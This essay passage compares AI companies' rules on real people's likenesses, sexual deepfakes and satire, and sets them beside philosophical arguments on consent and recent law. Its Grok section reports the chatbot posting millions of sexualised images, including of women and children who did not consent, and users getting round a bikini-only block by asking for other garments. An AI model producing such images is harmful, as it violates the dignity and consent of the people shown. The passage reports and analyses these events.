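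xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also barred violations of privacy and publicity rights, but it did not mention impersonation or false light. Instead it told users not to mislead people about the "nature and source of Outputs, including images". The 2026 policy still bars misleading others about the use of AI, in a list of legal breaches, but it now treats deceptive impersonation as a violation of the rights of the person impersonated. Anthropic moved the other way when it took its ban on posing as a human out of the privacy clauses and put it under disinformation.

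Companies whose likeness clauses do not mention degradation often cover it under harassment. Anthropic has banned shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing individuals since 2023, with only small changes to the clause. For a company that mainly sells text, this clause may matter as much as the one on impersonation, since a story can humiliate a named colleague without misleading anyone. Google's ban is broader and includes "the insulting of others", which taken literally would cover even joking insults. These clauses apply to all insults, with or without a person's likeness, so they offer no specific guidance on pictures.

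In its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, expects customers to act with respect for "the rights, safety, and dignity of others". It states this as an aim and doesn't explain what a dignified use of someone's voice would be. The practical remedy is based on consent, since people can file a report if they believe someone has used their voice without it.

ElevenLabs used to distinguish private people from public ones. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reports that the company banned impersonating private people without their consent, along with any impersonation intended to harm others. The company added a list of blocked political voices only after someone used its software to imitate Joe Biden. Under the older rule, users could apparently clone a film star's voice without consent if they meant no harm. Joanne Jang wanted OpenAI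 to avoid this kind of distinction between private and public people.

| Company and document | Date | Main words or effect | Ground | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | 20 November 2026 | No use "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Consent and deception; applies only if both are at issue | Anyone who has not agreed |
| OpenAI, service terms | 13 November 2026 | No reproducing a likeness "without express consent" | Consent | Any person, at least in uploaded pictures |
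| OpenAI, image guidance | 22 July 2025 | "Explicit consent" for edits; public figures may opt out of generation | Consent | Everyone against edits; public figures who object to generation |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | No impersonation to "mislead audiences" about origin | Deception | Audiences, and the people and organisations impersonated |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | No impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | Deception | Audiences, and people "living or dead" |
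| Microsoft, business code | 1 April 2025 | "Explicit and valid consent" for impersonation, plus disclosure | Consent and deception, as separate requirements | Any person, and audiences |
| Microsoft, Copilot terms | Undated | No creating or editing "without their permission" | Consent | Everyone except the user |
| SpaceXSI | 14 August 2026 | No violating publicity rights, deceptive impersonation or false light | Consent, deception and dignity, mostly through legal terms | People with the relevant legal rights; anyone deceptively impersonated |
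| Midjourney | Undated | No imagery that "could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm" | Mainly dignity; separate clauses on deception | Real people, "famous or otherwise" |
| ElevenLabs | 9 October 2026 | Respect for "rights, safety, and dignity"; reports of unauthorised voices | Dignity as an aim, consent in the complaints process | Others in general; people whose voices someone has used |

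### When a model produces what the policy forbids

A user might ask ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of a senator waiting for a bus. The senator has not consented, and viewers could easily mistake the picture for a photograph, so it seems to meet both of OpenAI's conditions. Yet OpenAI's 2025 guidance presents generating images of public figures as something the model can do until they object. OpenAI may not count making a picture as a "use" of someone's likeness until the user does something with it, or it may not care about harmless confusion, but the published wording doesn't settle either point.

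OpenAI seems to base its safeguards on harm rather than consent. In the Images 2.5 card, it warns that without safeguards the model's greater realism could make deepfakes of people, places and events more persuasive, and places cannot give consent. It is also concerned about political, sexual and other "sensitive imagery", which it says violates its policies, but the likeness clause does not mention sensitivity. A filter that follows this description would allow a picture of the senator waiting for her bus but might block one of her in handcuffs. That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the clause that users have agreed to.

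Other companies say that their filters don't exactly match their policies. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have violated its policy, and Midjourney warns that a prompt that gets past its automatic checks is not necessarily allowed. Users therefore can't learn the rules by seeing what a model will make.

The difference arises partly because a filter has to act before anyone has seen the picture, while staff deciding whether to suspend an account can act later and may have more evidence. ElevenLabs considers the content's purpose and context when it reviews possible violations. Google combines automated systems with human review and may restrict accounts after repeated violations. Its phrase "in order to deceive" is much more useful during this later review. If a user has posted the arrest picture under a false news headline, a reviewer has good evidence of deceit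 that no filter could have found in the prompt.

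## Sexual content

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney and xAI all forbid users to make the nude image of the actor, even with the label across it. Sexual content is therefore the strongest case for thinking that the rules rest on something other than preventing deception. Whether that is consent or dignity is harder to say, because some companies ban sexual images only when the person hasn't agreed to them, and others ban them altogether.

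### What the companies forbid

OpenAI bars "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" in a list of rules about protecting people. The labelled nude of the actor breaks this rule even if it doesn't break the separate likeness clause. If she asked for a nude of herself, the rule would not apply, though a filter might still block the picture.

Anthropic classes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, alongside bullying and humiliation. The same rule covers tools designed to produce such images and threats to share them. The restriction on tools may matter most for Claude, since someone could ask it to code an app that removes clothes from photographs. A separate rule bans all sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats. Claude should therefore refuse to write an explicit scene about a real person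 even if that person asks.

Google also has two bans, one on NCII and one on pornography of any kind. It introduced this wording in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, where it explained that it was naming NCII explicitly but not adding any new policy. Midjourney bans nudity and sexualised imagery of anyone, real or invented, to keep its site suitable for viewing at work. It also warns of "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people, which shows concern for the people depicted as well as the site's audience.

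xAI's current policy, published under the name SpaceXSI, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and depicting anyone's likeness in a pornographic manner. Neither clause mentions consent. But SpaceXSI presents both as examples of violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, and it is hard to see how a picture that the actor requested would violate either.

| Company | Where the ban on intimate images of real people appears | Would a label make the nude acceptable? | Would the actor's consent? |
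|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protecting people | No | Yes, under this clause |
| Anthropic | Cruel and abusive conduct | No | Not if it is sexually explicit |
| Google | Dangerous or illegal activities | No | Not if it is pornographic, unless Google makes an exception |
| Midjourney | Content suitable for work | No | No |
| SpaceXSI | Privacy and publicity rights | No | Unclear |

A company that bans all explicit content doesn't have to check whether anyone consented. But it also turns away a performer who wants synthetic pictures of herself to sell to her subscribers, and that refusal has little to do with her dignity or consent.

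### When an image is "of" someone

When someone makes a sexual deepfake of an actor, nobody films her and she doesn't take part in anything sexual. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) tries to explain why she can still object to the making of the picture, regardless of what anyone later does with it.

Benn starts with real photographs. A couple who have sex in a holiday flat have agreed to the sex, but not to being recorded by a camera the owner has hidden in the room. A sexual image therefore needs its own consent, separate from consent to the act, so it can need consent even when no act took place.

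This applies only if the image is of the person, and Benn thinks an image can be "of us" in two ways. It can look enough like us for others to identify us, or it can have what she calls a material connection to us, as a photograph does because light from our bodies helped to make it. A blurred photograph of someone's feet is still a photograph of that person, even if they wouldn't recognise it. Resemblance alone may not be enough. In an example Benn borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, but it hasn't drawn him because it has never seen him.

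Editing a photograph does not break either connection. Victorian portrait studios removed freckles and slimmed waists, and phones now apply filters before the user takes the picture. If someone put a filter over a real sexual photograph, the people in it would still have a say over it. Benn concludes that photographs and doctored images are not distinct enough for consent to matter for only one of them. She accepts that the connection ends at some point, for example when an image takes only a skin colour from a single pixel of someone's photograph.

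She uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition of pornography to explain how a holiday snap can become a sexual image. Under this definition, something is pornography if most of its intended audience can reasonably be expected to use it as pornography. The same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life* but would have been in *Hustler*. A deepfake similarly puts a person's face in a new setting. The definition doesn't require nudity, so it can also cover a picture of a woman in a bikini.

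One objection Benn considers is that it seems odd to say pornographers need the consent of everyone with a causal connection to an image. That would include the photographer, and a couple whose handprint in the wet paint of a fence appears in the picture. She replies that a person's claim gets stronger the more the image resembles them, but she leaves the marginal cases open. Another objection is that people sign away rights over their photographs whenever they accept a website's terms. Benn answers that such agreements are barely consent at all, and that nobody can give open-ended consent to sexual images.

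The material connection is harder to establish with image models. A user who types the actor's name draws on whatever the model learned from thousands of photographs, not on any one of them. But the result looks like her and the user meant it to, and Benn thinks that a fully synthetic image intended to make someone identifiable can also require consent. Her argument therefore rests mainly on likeness for typed prompts, while the material connection matters more for uploads.

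The weakest part of the argument is its premise that sexual images create a special demand for consent. Benn supports this premise by analogy with sex, which most readers will accept, but she doesn't say what makes sex special.

### Whether sexual fakes are worse than other fakes

Joona Räsänen, a philosopher at the University of Turku, disputes that premise in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (2026), which compares two cases. In one, Alex makes a sexual deepfake of Bella and posts it online. In the other, Charlie does the same with a non-sexual deepfake of Diane. Neither woman has consented, but most people think Alex has done something worse. Räsänen argues that lack of consent can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases, so there must be something special about sex.

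Many of the same people think it is fine to sell sexual videos of oneself on OnlyFans, a subscription site. Räsänen thinks the natural defence of that view is that sex is no big deal and can be as ordinary as eating. If so, a fake sex video of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, should be no worse than a fake video of her eating an apple. Meloni evidently disagreed, since she sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic fakes of her. Räsänen adapts the argument from one David Benatar made in 2002 about casual sex and rape. He argues only that people can't consistently accept OnlyFans and treat deepfakes as especially wrong, without defending deepfakes or condemning OnlyFans himself.

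Räsänen considers several solutions and rejects them all. One is that sexual fakes do more harm. He replies that an act can be wrong without doing harm, such as a rape the victim never finds out about. That is true, but harm could still make one wrong worse than another.

Another reply is that a sexual fake damages a woman's reputation, unlike a fake of her eating an apple. Räsänen imagines a racist society where people despise anyone who talks to a person of another race, and someone posts a fake video of such a conversation. He thinks the fault lies with the society's racism, not with a video in which nobody does anything wrong. This seems too generous to whoever made the video. Someone who posts the fake knowing how the neighbours will react is using their prejudice to harm the person shown.

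The philosopher Fiona Woollard gives the most promising reply, that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen asks why it should, unless sex is special, and argues that if sex is special then OnlyFans violates what is special about it. But sex could be special without that being true. Publishing someone's stolen diary is much worse than publishing their stolen shopping list, although they consented to neither. So diaries must be special in some way, yet nobody concludes that writers shouldn't publish their own diaries for money. A diary is special because its owner's control over it matters so much, and an owner who decides to publish is using that control.

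Sexual images could be special in the same way. A writer who has published one diary still has a say over the next, so this would also explain why a deepfake of an OnlyFans model is as wrong as one of Meloni, as Räsänen himself thinks it is. It doesn't explain why people care so much about controlling sexual images of themselves, but a company can write a rule about NCII without answering that question, provided the rule is based on consent and not on the idea that sex is shameful.

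### Fantasy and fabrication

If consent matters this much, it is puzzling that nobody needs permission for a sexual fantasy. Carl Öhman, whose thought experiment about a perfectly secret deepfake came up earlier, calls this the "pervert's dilemma". It consists of three claims that seem true but can't all be:

- Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
- Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally fine.
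- If nobody can ever share the deepfake and its subject can never find out, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Öhman's solution is to judge the practice of making pornographic deepfakes as a whole. He thinks one perfectly secret video, taken alone, is no worse than a daydream. But men make most of these videos, women are the usual targets, and the practice helps reduce women to sexual objects. Fantasy in itself doesn't play this role, because nearly everyone has fantasies. He compares the practice to a heap of sand, in which no single grain makes the difference.

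In *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020), the philosopher John Danaher raises two objections. First, he disputes the third claim because deepfakes are files, which people share and use to humiliate others. He knows of no deepfake that its maker couldn't share, and isn't sure he would object as strongly to one if it existed. Second, he argues that Öhman's solution is the familiar feminist criticism of all pornography, so anyone who doubts that criticism will also doubt the solution. The solution may also work badly for videos kept secret, since deepfakes contribute to oppression largely because people share them.

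Öhman's account is also a problem for anyone writing a policy, because it implies, as he accepts, that a secret pornographic deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence is worse than one of George W. Bush. The companies' rules protect both people equally. Benn's account explains that equal protection better, because Benn thinks the wrong lies in what the maker does to the person depicted, whereas Öhman thinks it lies mainly in what the practice does to women in general.

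### Grok in January 2026

By January 2025, xAI had prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". Six months later, it released a version of its image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women and children with requests for Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

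*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, estimated that at least 41% of the more than 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexualised material of this kind, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

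The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because 101 is a small count, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

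These estimates cover sexualised images in general, not only NCII. The Center counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Some of the images may also have shown invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves. The number that Grok made against somebody's will is therefore lower, though nobody has measured by how much.

Few viewers can have been deceived, because anyone who saw one of these Grok replies could usually also see the request that produced it. One woman wrote under a sexualised picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission", and demanded that Grok delete it. She was complaining about the lack of consent, and a label would not have helped because she already knew the picture was fake.

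On 8 January, X first limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Futurism noted that paying users could still undress people in images. On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) describes a narrower commitment that applies only where such images are illegal.

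The restrictions left large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept producing sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) found that men had less protection. Users can easily get round a rule that names one garment by asking for another. A woman who doesn't want a stranger to put her in a bikini probably doesn't want to be put in a leotard either, so a rule about consent would have covered both.

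Governments reacted quickly. France called the content "clearly illegal" on 2 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation ten days later, and California's attorney general began one too. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks before launching the feature.

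Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how data protection regulators in Ireland, Italy and Britain took a different approach, asking whether xAI had any lawful basis for processing people's photographs in this way. Processing them without one is a violation even if nobody is deceived or degraded. This complaint comes close to Benn's material connection, because it is about what the company did with a real photograph of a real person.

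Explicit fakes of prominent women were still on Grok's platform in June 2026, according to an investigation by the magazine *WIRED* reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones *WIRED* had identified. Its policy of August 2026 added the explicit ban on undressing real people, and Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. xAI had prohibited pornographic likenesses throughout, so the wording of its policy was not the main failure. But pictures in bikinis may not have counted as pornographic under the old clause, and the new wording, "an intimate or sexual context", fits them better.

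### Victims and public attitudes

Women are the usual victims. Benn cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those put women's faces on performers' bodies. That count came before models that can fake almost any image on request, so pornography may be a smaller share of deepfakes today.

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of My Body*, asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them without their consent. The researchers varied details such as whether the deepfake showed a sexual act and how the creator knew the respondent. Respondents strongly opposed making such deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially when they were sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who merely sought them out. Answers also varied with respondents' gender and attitudes to sexual consent.

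The sample was small and the scenarios were hypothetical. Still, the objection to making the deepfake matters to AI companies, because making it is the part they control. The objection also fits the earlier American survey, in which labelling a pornographic deepfake did not make it seem less wrong. Together, the studies suggest that most people would support refusing to generate the actor's nude even if the user promised to label it and keep it private. They don't show whether people object to the lack of consent or to the degradation, since a sexual deepfake made against someone's will usually involves both.

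### The law in the United States, Britain and the EU

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries". Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

An image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction." Realism is an odd criterion for a law about dignity. The woman who complained about Grok's picture of her was no less upset for knowing that everyone could tell it was fake. The definition would not cover an obviously animated nude of her, even if it were sent to everyone she works with.

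A label makes the test harder to apply. If "as a whole" refers only to the body and face, the labelled nude of the actor is a forgery. If it includes the words printed across her, a reasonable person could easily distinguish the picture from an authentic one, and its publisher might escape liability. The first reading is surely closer to what Congress wanted, since otherwise anyone could avoid the law by adding a caption. The realism test is meant to keep the crime narrow enough to survive a First Amendment challenge and to exclude cartoons and caricatures.

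If the image depicts an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the image isn't a matter of public concern, and that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts "in a public or commercial setting". A defendant might argue that this last condition rules out prosecution over a deepfake of an OnlyFans model who sells nude pictures of herself. Räsänen assumes that almost nobody would think such a fake less wrong than one of Meloni, but the Act could give the model weaker protection.

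British law covers more. In England and Wales it is a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one or ask someone else to, even without publishing it or intending harm. Campaigners had argued for this in terms of control. New Statesman (2025) quotes the Conservative peer Charlotte Owen's complaint that women "have lost the ability to choose who owns sexually explicit images of them". The creation offence has its own realism test, which requires the result to appear to be a photograph or film. Platforms also have duties, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

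The EU regulates both the tools and the people who use them. The AI Act bans systems designed to generate NCII, and a 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, fake images that make someone appear to take part in sexually explicit activities. The crime applies only if the maker makes the image accessible to the public and this is likely to cause serious harm, so it doesn't cover a picture that stays on the maker's computer. It may not cover simple nudity either.

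| | United States | England and Wales | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is making the image a crime if nobody publishes it? | No | Yes | No |
| Must it look real? | Yes | Yes, it must appear to be a photograph or film | It must make the person appear to take part in sexual activity |
| Is harm part of the offence? | Yes, for adults: intended or actual | No | Yes: serious harm must be likely |

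The companies' rules are stricter than all three. On paper, none of the companies requires an image to be realistic, cause harm or be published before its rule applies. A private company has more freedom than a legislature to set strict rules, because its refusal only denies the user a picture, while a criminal conviction can lead to prison.

### Drawings, stories and pictures nobody shares

A pencil drawing of the actor in bed with a co-star deceives nobody and probably falls outside the American and British offences. Öhman thinks the moral status of such drawings depends on their role in society, and he doubts that men commonly use them to oppress women. Danaher thinks Öhman reaches this conclusion too quickly, since the attitudes that lead a man to make a deepfake could also lead him to draw. Benn's argument seems to cover at least some drawings. She counts making a photograph look hand-drawn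 as a kind of editing, so a user who uploads the actor's photograph and asks for a nude sketch still needs the actor's consent.

The companies are right to include drawings in their rules. A drawing can still show a particular woman in a sexual scene that she didn't choose, and a user can have another program turn a detailed sketch into a photorealistic image. Drawing such a scene by hand raises the same moral question, but no company has to decide whether to help.

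Written erotica about real people is a harder case than sexual images of them. A story doesn't show the person's face or body, so it lacks Benn's material connection, and only the name identifies the person. The Take It Down Act covers visual depictions, and the British offence requires something that looks like a photograph or film. OpenAI's clause refers to intimate "content", which could include text, while Anthropic's NCII clause refers to "imagery". Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content still covers the story, and Google's would too if the user wanted the story for sexual gratification.

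Companies have good reasons to treat text more leniently. Readers know that somebody invented the scene, and novelists have long written about the sex lives of real people. But a company can still treat an explicit story about a named colleague as harassment and refuse it. Sexual role-play with a chatbot that imitates a celebrity raises similar problems.

The last case is a picture its maker never shares. British law makes creating it a crime, while American and EU criminal law mostly apply only once it is published. Midjourney's ban, like its other rules, covers private images too. In January 2026, by contrast, X restricted only what Grok posted publicly. That made the abuse less visible, but users could still download pictures from the app and post them on X themselves.

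## Satire of real people

A cartoon of a president as a baby deceives nobody and is made without the president's consent. The same is true of a nude image of an actor that is labelled as AI-generated. Companies almost always ban the nude, but few people want them to ban the cartoon.

*Satire* is ridicule that criticises a person, an institution or a habit, usually through exaggeration or irony. *Parody* is comic imitation of a recognisable style, such as that of an advertisement or a speech. A mock campaign advertisement in which a candidate boasts of his laziness parodies campaign advertisements and satirises the candidate. Parody can also be harmless, as when a choir sings an out-of-office message in the style of a psalm.

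A rule against deception permits satire as long as the audience recognises it as satire. A strict consent rule forbids almost all satire of real people, since politicians rarely agree to be ridiculed. A strict dignity rule also forbids much of it, because satirists often mean to humiliate. A company that relies on consent or dignity therefore needs an exception for satire, while one that relies on deception only has to judge whether the audience will recognise it.

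### Hustler v. Falwell

In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court decided whether a public figure could win damages for a vicious parody that nobody believed. Campari, the Italian drinks brand, had run advertisements in which celebrities described their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed its own version, a made-up interview with Jerry Falwell, a television preacher who led the conservative Moral Majority movement. In it, Falwell says his first time was drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the foot of the page not to take the parody seriously.

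Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and emotional distress. The judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because it found that no reasonable reader would think the page described real events. It still awarded Falwell $200,000 for emotional distress, in effect finding a serious harm to his dignity without any deception.

The Supreme Court accepted the jury's finding about readers and unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure who sues over the distress caused by such a publication must show that it contains a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Falwell could not show this because readers would not take the parody as a statement of fact.

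Falwell argued that this parody was outrageous enough to be treated differently from ordinary political cartoons. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that it was at best a poor relation of those cartoons, and thought public debate would lose little if the law could separate the two. But he doubted there was a principled way to do so. An "outrageousness" standard would let jurors award damages based on their tastes or their dislike of the publisher's views. Cartoonists had often set out to wound, and Rehnquist cited the example of Thomas Nast's campaign against William "Boss" Tweed, the corrupt New York politician.

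The ruling in Hustler v. Falwell limits what courts can do to publishers and does not oblige any company to generate parodies like the one of Falwell. Rehnquist's reasoning is still useful to anyone writing instructions for a filter, because "refuse outrageous mockery" is as vague for a model as it was for a jury. How a popular model applies that instruction also affects every satirist who uses it, not just one publisher, as a jury's verdict does.

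### Kohls v. Bonta and compulsory labels

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled the video as parody. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". On 17 September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued minutes later.

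One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who posted deepfakes. It banned digitally made or altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice saying that someone had manipulated the media for satire or parody. At the size the law required, the notice would have filled the whole screen in many of Kohls's videos.

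In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down on 29 August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that it had to use the least restrictive means. He thought the state could have relied on defamation law and fact-checking, or banned only false claims about matters such as when and where to vote. He also found the law too vague. A satirical clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and put off other voters, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her chances.

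California argued that parody fell outside the law because it doesn't claim to be an authentic record. But the state had earlier said that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and its lawyer later declined to say whether the law covered that video. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing, but he still ruled against the compulsory notice, writing that it "would kill the joke".

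Mendez was surely right that a notice filling the screen would spoil a joke. His argument is weaker against smaller labels, since Kohls put one on his own video and the joke seems to have survived. Mendez may also have expected too much of fact-checking, since viewers in the experiments still held a fake confession against the person shown after reading a warning. But those experiments tested serious confessions and accusations, and a joke may not have the same effect.

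The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down too, because a federal law, Section 230, stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. California has appealed, and the plaintiffs responded in March 2026 with Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), the latest filing listed by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. If California wins, its agreement not to enforce the law against platforms will end, and the courts may have to decide whether AB 2655 violates free speech.

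The injunction against AB 2839 protects only the plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The Bee also challenged a similar law in Hawaii. A federal judge struck it down in January 2026, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Hawaii's officials agreed to settle in May, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii*. Kohls has also sued over a Minnesota law.

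### Anthropic's exemption and its ban on humiliation

AI companies are private, so they can require labels that a state cannot. Anthropic bans impersonating real people to mislead an audience, but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The most obvious satire, such as a mock speech in which a senator thanks the oil industry for raising his children, hardly needs this exemption because it misleads nobody about who wrote it. The exemption matters more for deadpan work, such as a plausible press release in the senator's name.

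Anthropic doesn't explain what "clearly disclosed" means. If it requires a written notice, it could spoil a deadpan joke, much as California's law would have. An obviously satirical style might count as disclosure instead, which would be a better reading because the audience only needs to know that the depiction isn't real.

The exemption for satire is in the impersonation clause. It doesn't extend to the ban on using Claude to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals, which is in the section on cruel and abusive conduct and has no exception for satire. The wording suggests that Anthropic meant the exemption to be narrow. Anthropic writes "This section does not prohibit" when it wants an exception to cover a whole section, as it does for authorised security research, but the sentence about satire begins "This does not prohibit".

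Suppose a user asks Claude to write the secret diary of a senator who voted to cut school meals. In the diary, the senator weeps because his steak is cold, then reflects that hunger builds character. The piece is cruel and obviously invented. The ban on humiliation, taken literally, forbids it and most other political satire. But bullying, intimidation and harassment are things people do to a particular victim, often repeatedly. A diary that attacks a senator's vote and is written for general readers isn't much like those acts.

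Claude should therefore write the diary. It would have more reason to refuse if the user wanted to send the diary to the senator's daughter every morning, or wanted the jokes to be about his stammer. Keren-Paz's test of whether an insult relates to the target's conduct works well here, because the stammer has nothing to do with school meals. But Claude shouldn't use it as a general test of taste, because the senator's supporters may find even the steak outrageous.

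Claude should probably refuse to write *Hustler*'s parody interview with Falwell, because Anthropic's rules on sexually explicit content ban depictions of incest, again with no exception for satire. That ban is at least specific enough for a reviewer to apply without deciding how outrageous the joke was.

### Satire under the other companies' rules

The likeness clauses of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and SpaceXSI have no comparable exemption for satire, so whether an obvious parody is allowed depends on rules that mainly serve other purposes. Meta relies on disclosure on its platforms. It requires a label on AI videos that show people but not on still images, according to Punto Informatico's *Alexandr Wang di Meta pubblica un deepfake di Sam Altman*.

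| Company | Rule most likely to affect an obvious parody | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban on humiliating individuals | Forbidden if cruel, on a literal reading |
| OpenAI | Ban on harassment and defamation | Allowed, unless it amounts to harassment |
| Google | Ban on "the insulting of others" | Forbidden on a literal reading, unless Google makes an exception |
| Midjourney | Ban on pictures that could "harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm" | Depends on what counts as harm |
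| SpaceXSI | Ban on violating publicity rights | Depends on local law |
| Meta | Label on AI videos of people | Allowed on its platforms with a label |

OpenAI's likeness clause suits satire best, though perhaps by accident. It doesn't cover a parody that everyone understands, because such a parody confuses nobody. SpaceXSI's references to defamation and false light have a similar effect, because both depend on a false impression, but the effect of its ban on violating publicity rights is less predictable.

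A cartoonist could appeal to Google's exceptions for art or public benefit, but Google does not list satire itself. Midjourney's rule is the hardest to reconcile with satire, because good satire often damages its target's reputation and a strict reviewer would reject it for that.

### Satire that some people believe

Some satire depends on briefly fooling people. A user might want a realistic clip in which a health minister announces that hospitals will charge patients for looking out of the window. The announcement seems just about possible for ten seconds, until the minister explains the discount for patients who face the car park. A label at the start would ruin the joke, and the false belief is brief and does little damage, so a company can reasonably allow the clip without one.

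The same structure would be dangerous if the minister instead announced that every emergency department had closed, because someone with chest pain might stop watching after ten seconds and not seek help. A model can't predict how long people will watch, but it can assess what would happen if they stopped before the joke became clear.

Satire also loses its context when people share it. Kohls labelled his Harris video as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without saying so. Even readers who go to the original source disagree about what counts as satire. Alliance Defending Freedom notes that many fact-checkers have examined The Babylon Bee's articles for accuracy.

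An AI company cannot control captions or reposts, so it should judge a picture as if the caption had already been removed. The cartoon of the president as a baby is still a joke when it is reposted without a caption, because the absurdity is in the picture itself. The photorealistic picture of the candidate's arrest has nothing funny or exaggerated in it, even if the user says it is satire. Claude or ChatGPT could reasonably suggest adding a visible joke, such as police officers dressed as the candidate's donors, and refuse if the user insists on a plain news photograph.

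### Mocking private people

The Supreme Court's rule in Falwell's case covered public figures and officials, and the case for allowing unwelcome mockery is weaker when the target is a private person. Suppose an employee asks for a parody of a colleague's wedding speech that makes fun of how long he took to learn to drive, and wants to post it in the team's group chat. Everyone will know it is a joke, but it makes no point about a public matter, and the colleague has to see the people who read it every day. A ban on humiliation makes much more sense here than for the senator's diary.

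When a user asks a model for a joke about a colleague's failed driving test, the colleague may love it. Friends tease each other about such things, and a model that treated every affectionate joke as bullying would be tiresome. The colleague's consent would make the joke acceptable, but the model can't check whether he has given it. The model should therefore write something gentle, and refuse if the user says the aim is to make him cry. A similar request about a schoolchild calls for more caution.

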